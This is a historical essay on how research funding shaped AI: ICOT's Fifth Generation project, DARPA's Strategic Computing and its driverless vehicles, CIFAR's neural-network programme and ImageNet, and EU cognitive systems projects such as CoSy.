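The evaluators disagreed about the second decision. Bibel admired the Japanese for keeping long-range goals unchanged for so long. Warren thought that nobody could plan ten years of basic research in advance, and that the fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables had prevented changes of direction. Stevens wanted more corrections along the way. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes a less rigid process than Warren did, in which researchers were to plan each stage in detail only at the end of the one before, with a budget that depended on what they had achieved. ICOT also replaced its main language, a substantial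 change. But it kept its original commitment to logic and special hardware, and nothing in the plan required anyone to reconsider that commitment.

The speed target was little help because it was a fixed number that ignored how fast ordinary computers were improving. ICOT could meet it even if a commercial machine would have served a customer better. Warren wanted ICOT's applications compared with the best conventional alternatives, built with similar effort, and Gallaire wanted the comparisons to include costs. Shapiro suggested about fifty research grants of ¥10 million a year each, so that people who needed applications could build them with ICOT's software. The grants would have cost roughly a tenth of the project's average annual budget.

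All these suggestions came in 1992, after MITI had spent nearly all the money. If ICOT had made such comparisons before the final stage began in 1989, MITI would still have had nearly ¥25 billion to redirect. Spending it on neural networks would probably not have produced machine intelligence by 1992, because they too lacked the necessary computing power and data. Moving it from hardware to software would have been more useful. From April 1993, MITI paid for two more years of work, much of it to get KL1 running on ordinary Unix computers so that people elsewhere could use ICOT's software. ICOT could probably have started that work four years earlier.

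## The Strategic Computing programme, 1983–1993: dated demonstrations of things not yet invented

Strategic Computing was DARPA's attempt to build intelligent machines for the US armed forces within ten years. Many in Congress saw it as the answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, but DARPA did not commit to one approach as MITI had. It promised three military systems, set dates for the advances they would need, and paid universities and companies to work on all the parts at once. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the total cost at about $1 billion.

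Federal funding for AI research grew from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. The applied share rose from 58% to 69%, though funding for basic research also grew, from about $45 million to $85 million.

### Selling the plan

Robert Kahn, who had run IPTO since 1979, drafted the first proposal in September 1982, asking for up to $730 million over six years for microelectronics, supercomputers and AI. He believed that the cuts of the 1970s had left good researchers short of money, and that military uses would follow once the underlying technology improved, but he would not say exactly which uses, or when. He liked to compare the work to Lewis and Clark's expedition across North America, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers could have described their discoveries in advance.

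Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had run a NASA space flight centre and wanted target dates and measures of progress. He thought Kahn's research worthwhile, but members of Congress and their aides had told him that such a large sum needed a clear, hard-hitting proposal. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist known for her work on chip design, to rewrite the plan around military applications. Kahn later supplied the dates, on condition that the document named neither him nor Conway as its author. He got them by asking computer scientists around the country where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money. Most of them belonged to the community that DARPA already funded and hoped to receive the money themselves.

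The new plan offered the Army a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, the Air Force a computerised assistant for fighter pilots and the Navy a system for planning battles. One diagram in the plan presented the programme as a pyramid, in which chips and computers supported AI, and AI supported the applications. Another showed the same work as steps towards dated results. Researchers could take the pyramid as a promise of broad support, while Congress could take the second diagram as a delivery schedule. Roland and Shiman think the diagrams reflected incompatible ideas of how research works, which DARPA never reconciled.

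Cooper also presented Japan as a threat, although he and Kahn had gone there and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper later admitted that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies". Congress approved the programme in December 1983.

The three military applications took up much less of the budget than of the sales pitch. DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), allotted them only $48 million, or 16%, of the $295 million that the agency meant to spend from 1984 to 1986. Most of the rest was for the underlying technology and shared equipment, as Kahn wanted, though the plan also included the dates that Cooper wanted.

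Two members of a Defense Science Board panel on military uses of the new technology doubted that AI was ready. One of them, Frederick Brooks, had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers. He feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody could yet solve. The panel reported in December 1984, after DARPA had begun awarding contracts.

### A timetable for machine vision

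The Army's vehicle, which DARPA called the Autonomous Land Vehicle, depended above all on computer vision. DARPA set these goals for vision software, by fiscal year:

- **1986:** model and recognise simple terrain with crude objects in it.
- **1988:** recognise landmarks in simple terrain and match them with a map.
- **1990:** recognise and match both landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain, using rich descriptions of objects.
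- **1992:** carry out reconnaissance in surroundings that keep changing.

The finished vehicle would plan its own route and drive up to 50 km across country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h. DARPA estimated what its computers would have to do by scaling up from laboratory experiments:

| | Vehicle's requirement | Available in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the navigation program | 6,500 | About 2,000 |
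| Rules applied per second | 7,000 | 50–100 |
| Instructions per second for vision | 10–100 billion | 30–40 million |

The computers also had to fit into about 0.4 cubic metres and use less than a kilowatt. One university robot of the time needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so it would have to compute 15,000 times as fast as that robot, even in a corridor.

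DARPA could reasonably guess when computers would be fast enough, because chips had been improving steadily for years. It had no such trend for software. Nobody knew which method would let a computer recognise a road in any light, or whether a single method could do it. DARPA assumed that researchers would answer these questions in time to meet its goals for 1990 and 1992.

### Driving to a deadline

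Clinton Kelly, who was in charge of the vehicle at DARPA, wanted a tighter timetable. He asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable. He thought their answers were too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent". When they objected, he settled for less.

In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months, to Martin Marietta, an aerospace company. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. DARPA then added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. The research groups meant to invent better vision methods could contribute little by then, because most had signed their contracts only a few months earlier or had not signed them yet.

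The vehicle was an eight-wheeled box about three metres high. A video camera filmed the road ahead, and software found the road's edges in each picture and calculated a line down the middle. Another program then steered along that line. Roland and Shiman describe four main demonstrations:

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow 1 km of fairly straight paved road, using vision for at least 75% of the way | Covered 1,016 m at about 3.5 km/h, using vision for 870 m |
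| November 1985 | Drive at 10 km/h on a straight road and 3 km/h round a sharp curve, stop at a T-junction, turn round and repeat the course, using vision throughout | Passed |
| June 1986 | Follow the road with an overhauled vision system | Passed, and repeated for the press a few weeks later |
| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h and average 10 km/h | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered round plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h |

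The dates influenced what the engineers built. They had only nine months before the first demonstration, so they bought mostly standard parts. Their image processor was not especially good, but they chose it because they could get it immediately and a Maryland researcher already knew how to use it.

Following a road was much harder than expected. Low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac caused errors in the software, as did shadows, fresh patches of asphalt and dirt from other vehicles. Maryland's first program sometimes computed that the road folded back underneath itself. The next one assumed that the ground was flat, so it was quick but inaccurate. A third could handle hills but not curves, and a fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. One observer worried that the schedule was pushing the company to cut corners by using the flat-ground program.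 Another contractor's obstacle-avoidance software was so specialised that it worked on roads but not in a car park.

DARPA had also meant the vehicle as a test bed where university researchers could try risky ideas. But Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, which left little time for anyone else's experiments. Because DARPA kept asking for more speed, the company also had to neglect research that was best done slowly, such as finding better ways to divide a picture into its parts.

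The outdoor tests had some value because they exposed problems that a laboratory might never have revealed. The vehicle's most impressive drive took place outside the four main demonstrations, in the summer of 1987, when a visiting team from the company Hughes used it to test new planning software. In that test, it became the first autonomous vehicle to drive across open country, around gullies, bushes and rocks, on a route it had chosen from a digital map.

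A panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project that November, the day after the last demonstration. The vehicle's top speed was still a third of the plan's target. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". He said its engineers spent much of their time "shopping" for existing techniques instead of using the new ones that DARPA was paying researchers to develop. Kanade's university was building a rival vehicle, so he was not a neutral judge, but the engineers' choices support his complaint.

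DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and cancelled the project in April 1988, having spent more than $13 million on its first phase. The Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle and had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the project's vehicle was huge, slow and painted white.

### NavLab

Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, had long worried that the company would be too busy with demonstrations to try experimental software. He also wanted to see "what a university could do with a lot less money". In 1985 Carnegie Mellon offered to convert two Chevrolet vans for less than $1.2 million. Budget cuts reduced this to one van, NavLab, which the university was testing by early 1986.

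Chuck Thorpe, who ran the project, liked to say that the NavLab van carried graduate students as well as power, computers and sensors. The students could fix a fault and try again on the spot. In early tests the van moved at ten centimetres per second, about a tenth of the speed of Martin Marietta's first demonstration. Thorpe's team had no speed target, so it could work on detecting the road accurately and wait for faster computers.

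In 1988 one of the graduate students, Dean Pomerleau, published a paper on ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer. Maryland's researchers had written rules for finding road edges, but Pomerleau trained his network on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. According to the Good Science Project, a group that studies how funders support research, ALVINN at first performed about as well as Carnegie Mellon's hand-written methods.

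It soon did much better. Thorpe's son was born in 1986, and Thorpe had thought the boy might turn sixteen and drive on the Pennsylvania Turnpike before NavLab could. By 1990 Pomerleau was ready to take the van there. In 1995 he and another student travelled from Washington to San Diego in a later vehicle, which steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Its new vision system combined ideas from ALVINN with a more conventional model of the road. Nobody had planned any of this in 1983, and Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks.

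NavLab's best results came after DARPA had cancelled Martin Marietta's vehicle, and NavLab's successors had much faster computers. In 1987, when both vehicles were running, Martin Marietta's had the more impressive record. Carnegie Mellon also had advantages unrelated to deadlines. Its laboratories were used to sharing money and equipment, and they had robot vehicles before the programme began. These differences make it unfair to conclude that a university with time did better than a company with deadlines.

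NavLab may even have depended on its rival. DARPA's spending on computer vision rose from $2–3 million a year to $8–9 million when Strategic Computing started, and Congress might not have approved the increase without the promise of a driverless vehicle. The rival's public demonstrations also drew the attention of politicians and the press, so NavLab could fail without them watching.

The comparison does support a narrower point, also seen with Dragon, about new methods that are not yet better than old ones. Pomerleau could keep working on a network that only equalled his colleagues' software, but Martin Marietta's engineers would have found that hard to justify with a demonstration due every few months.

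### The pilot's assistant and the Navy's planner

The other two applications had more enthusiastic customers. The Air Force's Pilot's Associate combined five expert systems to help a pilot plan, watch for faults and choose tactics. In a simulated flight in March 1988, it took 180 minutes to make 30 minutes' worth of decisions, which was roughly on schedule. But existing technology could not do some essential tasks, such as recognising certain manoeuvres and predicting where they would lead, and the system never entered service. The Navy's planner did best. Its developers installed a test version near the Pacific Fleet's command centre in Pearl Harbor, fed it the centre's incoming data and improved it as naval officers tried it out. By 1987, the Good Science Project reports, it could do work in 90 minutes that had taken 15 hours. The planner benefited from the Navy's close involvement and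 relied mainly on expert systems, which already worked fairly well, whereas the Army's vehicle needed new methods of computer vision.

### Why the parts did not join up

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed "for want of connection". Cooper had expected the applications to pull new technology out of the laboratories. But DARPA started the applications and the research at about the same time, so the engineers had to begin with whatever they could buy. Later, they had reason to keep parts that worked rather than switch to new ones that might fail in public.

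Longer deadlines did not solve this problem either. DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon to combine vision software from about a dozen research groups into a single system for Martin Marietta to use. The groups used different computers and programming languages, and much of what they had developed indoors failed outdoors. Thorpe's team eventually decided it was easier to write its own software. It passed some useful programs to Martin Marietta, but very little of the other groups' work reached either vehicle.

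Cooper's planning resembled that of the Apollo programme, in which NASA worked backwards from the Moon landing to a series of dated steps. Roland and Shiman argue that this was possible for Apollo because its engineers had all the components or could readily develop them. Strategic Computing still had to invent many of its components, and nobody could know in advance what they would look like or how they would fit together.

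Their verdict is harsher than that of most people who worked on the programme, who thought it had made a historic contribution to computing. The two historians had a difficult relationship with DARPA, which commissioned their book, withdrew its funding before they had finished and never gave them full access to its records. They still credit several parts of the programme. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and DARPA helped to establish computers with many processors. The programme achieved a good deal if its aim was Kahn's, to strengthen the underlying technology, but it did not produce the broad machine intelligence that both men had promised.

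Setting dates did not even make DARPA accountable. In the late 1980s it let Strategic Computing fade from view and turned to high-performance computing for science. Congress never asked for a final account of what the $1 billion had bought.

The Good Science Project, whose account draws heavily on Roland and Shiman's book, is kinder to the Army's vehicle. It argues that the vehicle gave vision researchers a common problem and may have done more for the underlying technology than the other two applications combined. It also praises DARPA for shifting its support to NavLab within a few years. The praise is fair, but the evidence for the claims about the vehicle is weaker. Carnegie Mellon's earlier robot, Terregator, was following roads outdoors in December 1984, five months before Martin Marietta's first demonstration. The vehicle probably helped researchers more by attracting money than by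 showing them what to work on.

### Paying for the result

DARPA later offered prizes for driverless vehicles. Like a milestone, a prize has a fixed test and date, but the funder does not have to choose a team or approve its plan, and pays only if somebody succeeds.

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle was fastest to complete a course of about 230 km through the Mojave Desert, within a limit of ten hours. The vehicles had to drive without any human help. Teams received the route, as a list of satellite-navigation points, only about two hours before the start. DARPA did not help pay for building the vehicles. Fifteen vehicles set off and none finished. Carnegie Mellon's went furthest, getting stuck after about 12 km.

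DARPA doubled the prize and held another race, of about 210 km, in October 2005. This time five vehicles finished. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, averaging about 31 km/h, and two vehicles from Carnegie Mellon came second and third. Stanley had covered about four times the distance that DARPA had wanted from its Army vehicle, more than a decade after the original plan ended.

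The prize was smaller than the $13 million that DARPA spent on Martin Marietta's vehicle, but the figures are not comparable because universities, companies and sponsors paid for the vehicles, including those that lost. The teams also had satellite navigation, better laser sensors, far faster computers and two decades of publicly funded research to build on. A similar prize in 1985 would probably have gone unclaimed for years, and few universities could have afforded to compete for it. Prizes seem better suited to getting people to combine and improve existing technology than to supporting a student like Pomerleau before anyone knows whether his idea will work.

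The races did bring together people who went on to build commercial driverless cars. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, which later became Waymo. By 2025 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, and it was still carrying passengers on city streets in late 2026. By the company's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. They still make mistakes, and Waymo has recalled their software several times to correct faults such as driving past stopped school buses.

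## Neural networks before 2012: a small grant without milestones

ALVINN, the network that learned to steer a van, came from a line of research that funders had already backed and dropped once. Neural networks now underlie the leading AI systems, and people who favour patient funding often trace that success to a small Canadian grant that began in 2004, when the field was out of favour for the second time.

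### Learning from errors

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, joined by connections whose different strengths are called weights. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results and sends on a signal that depends on the total. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs are right.

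In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory introduced the perceptron, which had a single layer of adjustable weights. Whenever it gave a wrong answer, a simple rule nudged the weights towards producing the right one. In *The Long Game of Research*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi recalls a New York Times report that the Navy expected the invention to lead to a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

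Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out what such a network could not do in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The simplest example is a unit that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose it fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold *t*, where each input *x* is 0 or 1. Then:

- With both inputs off it must stay silent, so *t* is at least 0.
- With either input on alone it must fire, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than *t*.
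- With both on it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ is at most *t*.

But two numbers that are each greater than *t* add up to more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so no weights will work. A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit fires when the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they suspected that adding layers would be unproductive, and nobody had a good way to train hidden units. American agencies became much less willing to fund neural network research after the book appeared, although some work continued through the 1970s.

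Backpropagation made hidden layers trainable. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986, long after its mathematics had appeared in theses. The program runs an example through the network and measures the error at the output. It then works backwards, layer by layer, calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Finally, it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

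At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun used the method to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image. A network that learns to recognise a stroke in one corner can therefore recognise it in another. By the late 1990s, machines based on his work were reading at least a tenth of the cheques written in the United States.

But networks with many layers were very hard to train. The response function most researchers used multiplied the error signal by at most a quarter at each layer. If the weights were around 1, a signal passed back through five layers kept less than a thousandth of its strength (0.25⁵), so the earliest layers hardly learned. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Jürgen Schmidhuber in Munich, analysed this problem in 1991. Rival methods such as support vector machines were easier to train, had a clearer theory and did as well or better on the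 small data sets of the time. By the early 2000s, only a small group that included Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal was still committed to neural networks.

### The Canadian programme

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is a non-profit that pays researchers at different universities to work together. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want military money, and joined CIFAR's first programme, on AI and robotics. In 2004 he, Bengio and others persuaded the institute to start another, called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. According to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), the proposal aimed to "fully realize how the brain learns and interprets visual information" and to build machines that learn as people do. These aims were at least as ambitious as anything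 in Japan's Fifth Generation plan.

Mel Silverman, who advised CIFAR on which proposals to accept, was a physician and knew little about the dispute over neural networks. He noticed that the other scientists at the meeting went quiet whenever Hinton spoke.

The grant is usually put at about C$10 million over ten years, and the institute's accounts make this plausible. Industry Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2013) gives a federal contribution of $25 million for 2007 to 2012, about a third of CIFAR's revenue. That implies total revenue of about $15 million a year, or a little over $1 million for each of the dozen or so programmes it ran. Split equally among the fifteen or so people who attended the meeting with Silverman, C$1 million a year would be about C$67,000 each, which might pay for a student or two but not a laboratory.

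Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), describes CIFAR's rules. Members stay at their own universities and meet two or three times a year. They receive some money for research, with extra for risky joint projects. Each programme runs for at least five years before outside experts chosen by CIFAR review it for renewal. In practice the timing varied. CIFAR's page on its neural networks programme, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, gives renewal dates of 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025.

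Besides computer scientists, the members included neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists. Hinton directed the programme until 2013. LeCun, by then at New York University, and Andrew Ng of Stanford were also members. In 2005 the members started a week-long summer school in Toronto, with 28 students. The 2007 timetable, in the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), lists Hinton's "An efficient way to learn deep generative models" and Bengio's lecture "Deep Architectures for Baby AI", alongside talks on human and animal vision.

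Hinton's lecture covered the group's best-known result. In 2006 he and his colleagues had published a way to train deep networks, meaning those with many layers, one layer at a time:

1. Train the first layer on unlabelled images until it captures common patterns in them.
2. Fix its weights and use its outputs as the training data for the second layer.
3. Repeat this for each further layer.
4. Adjust the whole network together, using labelled examples.

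By the last step the early layers already detected something useful, so the weak error signals reaching them mattered less. The work made deep networks respectable enough for more students to try them.

In the summer of 2009, Hinton's students applied deep networks to speech. *Canada helped lay the foundations for today's AI boom* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that their system recognised the basic sounds of speech better than anything companies had produced in thirty years. Microsoft and IBM each took one of the students as an intern. Hinton offered a third, Navdeep Jaitly, to the maker of the BlackBerry phone, which declined, so Jaitly went to Google.

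### The ImageNet contest

A result in a photograph-recognition contest converted most other researchers. Fei-Fei Li, then a young professor of computer science, had begun working on a very large collection of labelled images in 2006, when most of her colleagues were trying to improve their programs rather than their data. The collection, ImageNet, grew to more than 14 million pictures. From 2010 its organisers ran an annual contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and it made an error only if all five were wrong.

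| Entry | Error rate | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner | 28.2% | Features designed by hand |
| 2011 winner | 25.8% | Features designed by hand |
| 2012 runner-up | 26.2% | Features designed by hand |
| 2012 winner, AlexNet | 15.3% | Deep convolutional network |

Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, their supervisor in Toronto. It lowered the contest's best error rate by 10.5 percentage points in one year, which would have taken more than four years at the previous rate of 2.4 points a year. The best of the older systems had stopped improving. Within a few years, nearly every team in the contest was using deep networks.

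### What patience can take credit for

In *Our Story*, CIFAR credits itself with "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence", and journalists often agree. BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men's Dreams* attributes Canada's concentration of experts partly to the institute's "funding neural net research when it was anything but fashionable". LeCun, whom the article places in Toronto, spent only about a year there in the late 1980s and developed convolutional networks mostly at Bell Labs, which AT&T funded.

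Krizhevsky trained all of AlexNet's layers at once on labelled pictures, instead of using the layer-by-layer training that the programme was known for. The network used units that pass on any positive total unchanged, so error signals no longer shrank by three-quarters or more at every layer. The programme deserves some credit for these units, because groups led by Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all published work on similar ones between 2009 and 2011. Krizhevsky had also created a smaller set of 60,000 labelled pictures, CIFAR-10, which he named after the institute and used to develop his software.

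The programme could not have supplied the computing power. Krizhevsky trained his network in five to six days on two graphics processors, chips developed for video games that can do thousands of simple calculations at once. Ng and two colleagues had reported in 2009 that such chips could train some networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. At that ratio, each attempt would have taken more than a year without them, and Krizhevsky needed many attempts.

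ImageNet had different backers. Li has said that reviewers rejected her applications for federal money to build it, while Google and Microsoft were among the companies that supported her research. She finished the first version only after she began hiring people through Amazon's online marketplace to label the pictures. This is probably the strongest candidate in this history for a funder's missed chance to speed things up, because collecting and labelling pictures was ordinary work that a researcher could have scheduled. A few hundred thousand dollars in 2006 might have brought the contest forward.

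Other funders also supported neural networks before 2012. Canada's national research council for science and engineering paid for some of Hinton's work. The Gatsby foundation, a British charity, financed a research unit that he set up in London between 1998 and 2001. DARPA started a programme called Deep Learning in 2009. CIFAR notes in a history of its first forty years that by 2010 Google was using LeCun's kind of network to blur faces in Street View, and DARPA was using it to spot distant obstacles.

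The best evidence that the breakthrough did not depend on CIFAR is that Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, had most of AlexNet's ingredients a year before AlexNet. He and Hochreiter had published long short-term memory, a network design that lets error signals survive over long sequences, in 1997. In 2011 his colleague Dan Cireșan led a team that trained deep convolutional networks on graphics processors and won a contest in recognising traffic signs, with about half as many errors as people made. A Swiss agency for applied technology paid for part of the group's image work through an ordinary grant for a project on filling in forms.

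The government's evaluators were more cautious than the journalists. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warned that it was difficult to credit CIFAR with any particular outcome, because most of its projects had several funders and its members did much of the relevant work in their main jobs.

Better funding for deep networks could have gained only a few years. Graphics processors became easy to program for general purposes in 2007 and ImageNet appeared in 2009, so the wait for a result once both were available was about three years. Larger grants in 1998 would have paid to train more students, but their computers would have limited what they could do. CIFAR most plausibly shortened the final wait by keeping a scattered group of researchers in touch, so that an idea from Montreal or New York reached Toronto within months.

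### The grants nobody remembers

The Canadian programme is famous because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how often patient funding works. Judging a method only by its successes is called survivorship bias. If a hundred small groups had each received ten years of funding with few demands and ninety-nine had produced little, people would still tell the story of the one that succeeded.

CIFAR's other programmes provide a partial check on conclusions drawn from Hinton's, which Research Money calls the institute's most notable success. CIFAR was running 14 programmes in 2017, and most are renewed at least once, according to the magazine's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. One on gravity has continued since 1986, and one on population health influenced policy in many countries. CIFAR's annual reports counted 36 contributions to "transformative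 social or technical innovation" over four years from 2011, but that standard is so generous that it is hard to tell which programmes disappointed.

A closer comparison is the AI and robotics programme that Hinton joined in 1987. The same institute backed it, it included some of the same people, and it ran for about a decade. Its members did respected work in computer vision and knowledge representation, and helped set up a network linking universities with companies. It did not produce a breakthrough in neural networks, even though backpropagation was already available. The later programme's most obvious advantage was much faster computers.

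Such grants could still be worthwhile if, as Langford argues, a few large payoffs can justify many failures. Ignoring inflation and exchange rates, the $1 billion that DARPA spent on Strategic Computing would have paid for about a hundred ten-year programmes like Hinton's. But nobody knows whether one in a hundred or one in ten thousand such programmes would succeed on the scale of deep learning, and one famous success isn't enough to estimate the rate.

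### If reviewers had wanted milestones in 2008

Reviewers checking milestones in 2008 would have had some results to examine. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the network Hinton's group published in 2006 made 125 mistakes, compared with about 140 for a support vector machine. LeCun's convolutional networks had done better than both in the 1990s, helped by built-in knowledge about images. Nobody had yet shown that the new method worked on large photographs. The programme had also promised to explain how the brain learns, but it was far from an explanation, and neuroscientists still do not have a complete one.

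Its rivals would have looked stronger. Researchers who designed visual features by hand were improving their scores in annual contests, and digital cameras already contained face detectors based on other learning methods. Schmidhuber's group would have fared no better than Hinton's, since it did not win its first contests, in handwriting recognition, until 2009. A reviewer comparing scores would have moved the money to hand-designed features, four years before progress on them stalled. Vardi remembers this attitude from an industrial laboratory in the early 1990s, where a colleague's pioneering research on data mining received little appreciation because after two years it was "not clear that it is going anywhere".

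Different milestones could have led to the opposite verdict. In 2004 hardly anyone could train a network with many layers, and by 2006 Hinton's group could. A reviewer who understood why that mattered would have seen it as an intermediate sign that the group was capable and not lost. The result took only two years, so even a three-year grant could have passed an expert review. But someone would have had to choose training such a network as a milestone in advance, and the proposal's emphasis on the brain might well have led them to choose something else.

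CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008. This was the right decision, but it did not necessarily take unusual insight, because the institute renewed most of its programmes. From 2011 to 2016 its peer reviews rated between 78% and 89% of researchers "outstanding" or "excellent", the top categories. The institute does sometimes close programmes. In its 2025 review, it closed the one on quantum information science and renewed three others, including Hinton's old one (CIFAR, 2025). If it had closed Hinton's in 2008, he, Bengio and LeCun would still have had permanent university posts, students and other grants. They would probably have lost a year or two, and the team in Lugano might have become famous instead.

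## European cognitive systems research and the Human Brain Project, 2002–2023

CIFAR let Hinton's small group choose its own aims and asked for little paperwork. The European Commission funded similar research, into what it called "artificial cognitive systems", but through contracts that required deliverables and reviews. In 2002 it asked for systems that could perceive, understand and interact with their surroundings and "evolve in order to achieve human-like performance". Researchers on CoSy, one of the projects it chose, quoted this aim in their proposal and said it would stay far out of reach for many years. In 2013 the Commission also backed the much larger Human Brain Project, which became known for promising a simulated human brain within ten years.

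### Three countries and a yearly review

Applicants to the cognitive systems programme had to form a consortium of at least three organisations from three countries and list what each would deliver. Outside experts reviewed the work about once a year. Partners in large projects planned only the next eighteen months in detail and then revised the plan, so the system was somewhat looser than Hari and Hari's complaint about EU milestones suggests.

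CoSy, short for "Cognitive Systems for Cognitive Assistants", started in September 2004 and ran for four years. Its seven founding partners came from five countries, with the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm as coordinator and Aaron Sloman and Jeremy Wyatt leading the work at Birmingham. They blamed the slow progress of robotics partly on fragmentation. Separate teams studied vision, learning, language and movement, and the resulting robots had an "insect-like" intelligence: they could not explain what they were doing, take advice or give it. The partners wanted to combine these abilities in one machine, and planned three scenarios:

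- **The Explorer** would learn its way around a building.
- **The PlayMate** would handle objects, for example by copying a structure that someone else had built.
- **The Philosopher** would build on the other two. It would explain what it had done and why, and say what would have happened if it had acted differently.

They also promised a body of theory, open software, workshops and summer schools. Their distant goal was a robot with the abilities of a small child, but they did not promise one, and wrote that they would not achieve even "a large subset" of their long-term targets. The Commission funded them, which is one case against Winfield's view that applicants have to exaggerate. However, the Commission had asked for a long-term vision, which made it easier to admit how far away the goal was.

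By the end the partners had working robots for the first two scenarios. One learned the layout of rooms while a person showed it round, and the other talked about simple objects on a table and moved them. The partners seem not to have built a comparable robot for the Philosopher. Sloman mostly studied what future robots would need, and did not write the code for these ones. One of the project's deliverables, in 2005, was a study of this kind, so theoretical work was possible under a contract that required deliverables.

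Two years into the project, Sloman and colleagues used a blurry photograph of a cup and saucer to show what machine vision could not yet do. Most people can see where they could grip the cup and how they would have to turn their fingers at each point along the rim. The team asked widely but could not find a vision system that could work out how to act on a surface from seeing it. They thought a robot could not learn this by storing links between what it sensed and how it moved, because the number of combinations was astronomical. Robots have since learned to grasp unfamiliar objects largely through neural networks trained on many examples, a method quite close to the one the team had ruled out. Describing the problem well had not helped the team predict what would solve it.

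### What the researchers told the Commission

In July 2011 Cécile Huet, an official in the Commission unit that ran the programme, spent several days with leading robotics researchers. She wrote up their complaints in the conference report of the Berlin Summit on Robotics (2011), noting that her chapter was not necessarily the Commission's official view. All the researchers were academics, as she acknowledged, so companies might have complained about other things.

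They told her that forcing people to work together was a mistake. They also thought that the chosen projects concentrated too much on showing what robots could do, "leading to hacks", and too little on basic ideas that would take time to impress the public. Kanade made a similar complaint about DARPA's driverless vehicle. They said the Commission should not try to prevent duplication in basic research either, since competing approaches produce new ideas.

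Oliver Brock of the Technical University of Berlin made a related argument in the same report. He said researchers had to show that their results had immediate uses, so they started from an application, split it into parts and solved each part separately. He thought this had influenced which questions they asked. In 1966, SRI wanted its robot Shakey to function independently in realistic surroundings, and a US funding call of 2006 still described much the same goal.

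The Commission's next call would include money for "speeding up progress towards smarter robots through targeted competition", and Huet wanted to test her own ideas for it on the researchers. They warned her that teams might tune their systems to win. They said that contests run by PASCAL, a European machine-learning network, had changed the field at first but now produced only minimal improvements. She concluded that a contest had to be hard enough to raise deep problems but not so hard that current methods were irrelevant.

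The group also discussed a proposal to stop projects halfway through if they had missed their targets, but preferred to increase support gradually as a project succeeded. In another chapter, Andrew Davison of Imperial College London pointed out that a project that has met only 1% of its goals at the halfway point may still be on schedule if its progress is accelerating, as happened with the sequencing of the human genome. If the amount completed keeps doubling, it takes fewer than seven doublings to get from 1% to 100%. Stopping projects that missed their halfway targets would have ended such a project, and increasing support gradually would have given it very little.

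### A child, a ladder and a box

Sloman had been working on a better way to judge progress since November 2002, when DARPA's director, Tony Tether, asked for metrics at a meeting on cognitive systems. A metric usually means a number. Sloman replied that researchers can state a target precisely without one, by describing in detail what a machine should be able to do. He proposed writing hundreds or even thousands of short film scripts, which he called scenarios, about a robot with some of the abilities of a child aged two to five. His main example involves a box on a high shelf:

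| Situation | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| The ladder is in place | Climb up, take the box and climb down |
| The ladder is too far to one side | Notice that the box is out of reach, climb down, move the ladder and try again |
| The ladder is lying across the room | Drag it over, lean it against the wall and climb |
| Someone asks the robot why it is climbing | Answer "To get the box", not "To get to the top of the ladder" |
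| Someone asks if the ladder would be safe with its foot against the wall | Say no, and give a sensible reason |
| At a safe angle, another child's ladder is too short | Suggest moving its foot closer to the wall, and offer to hold it |
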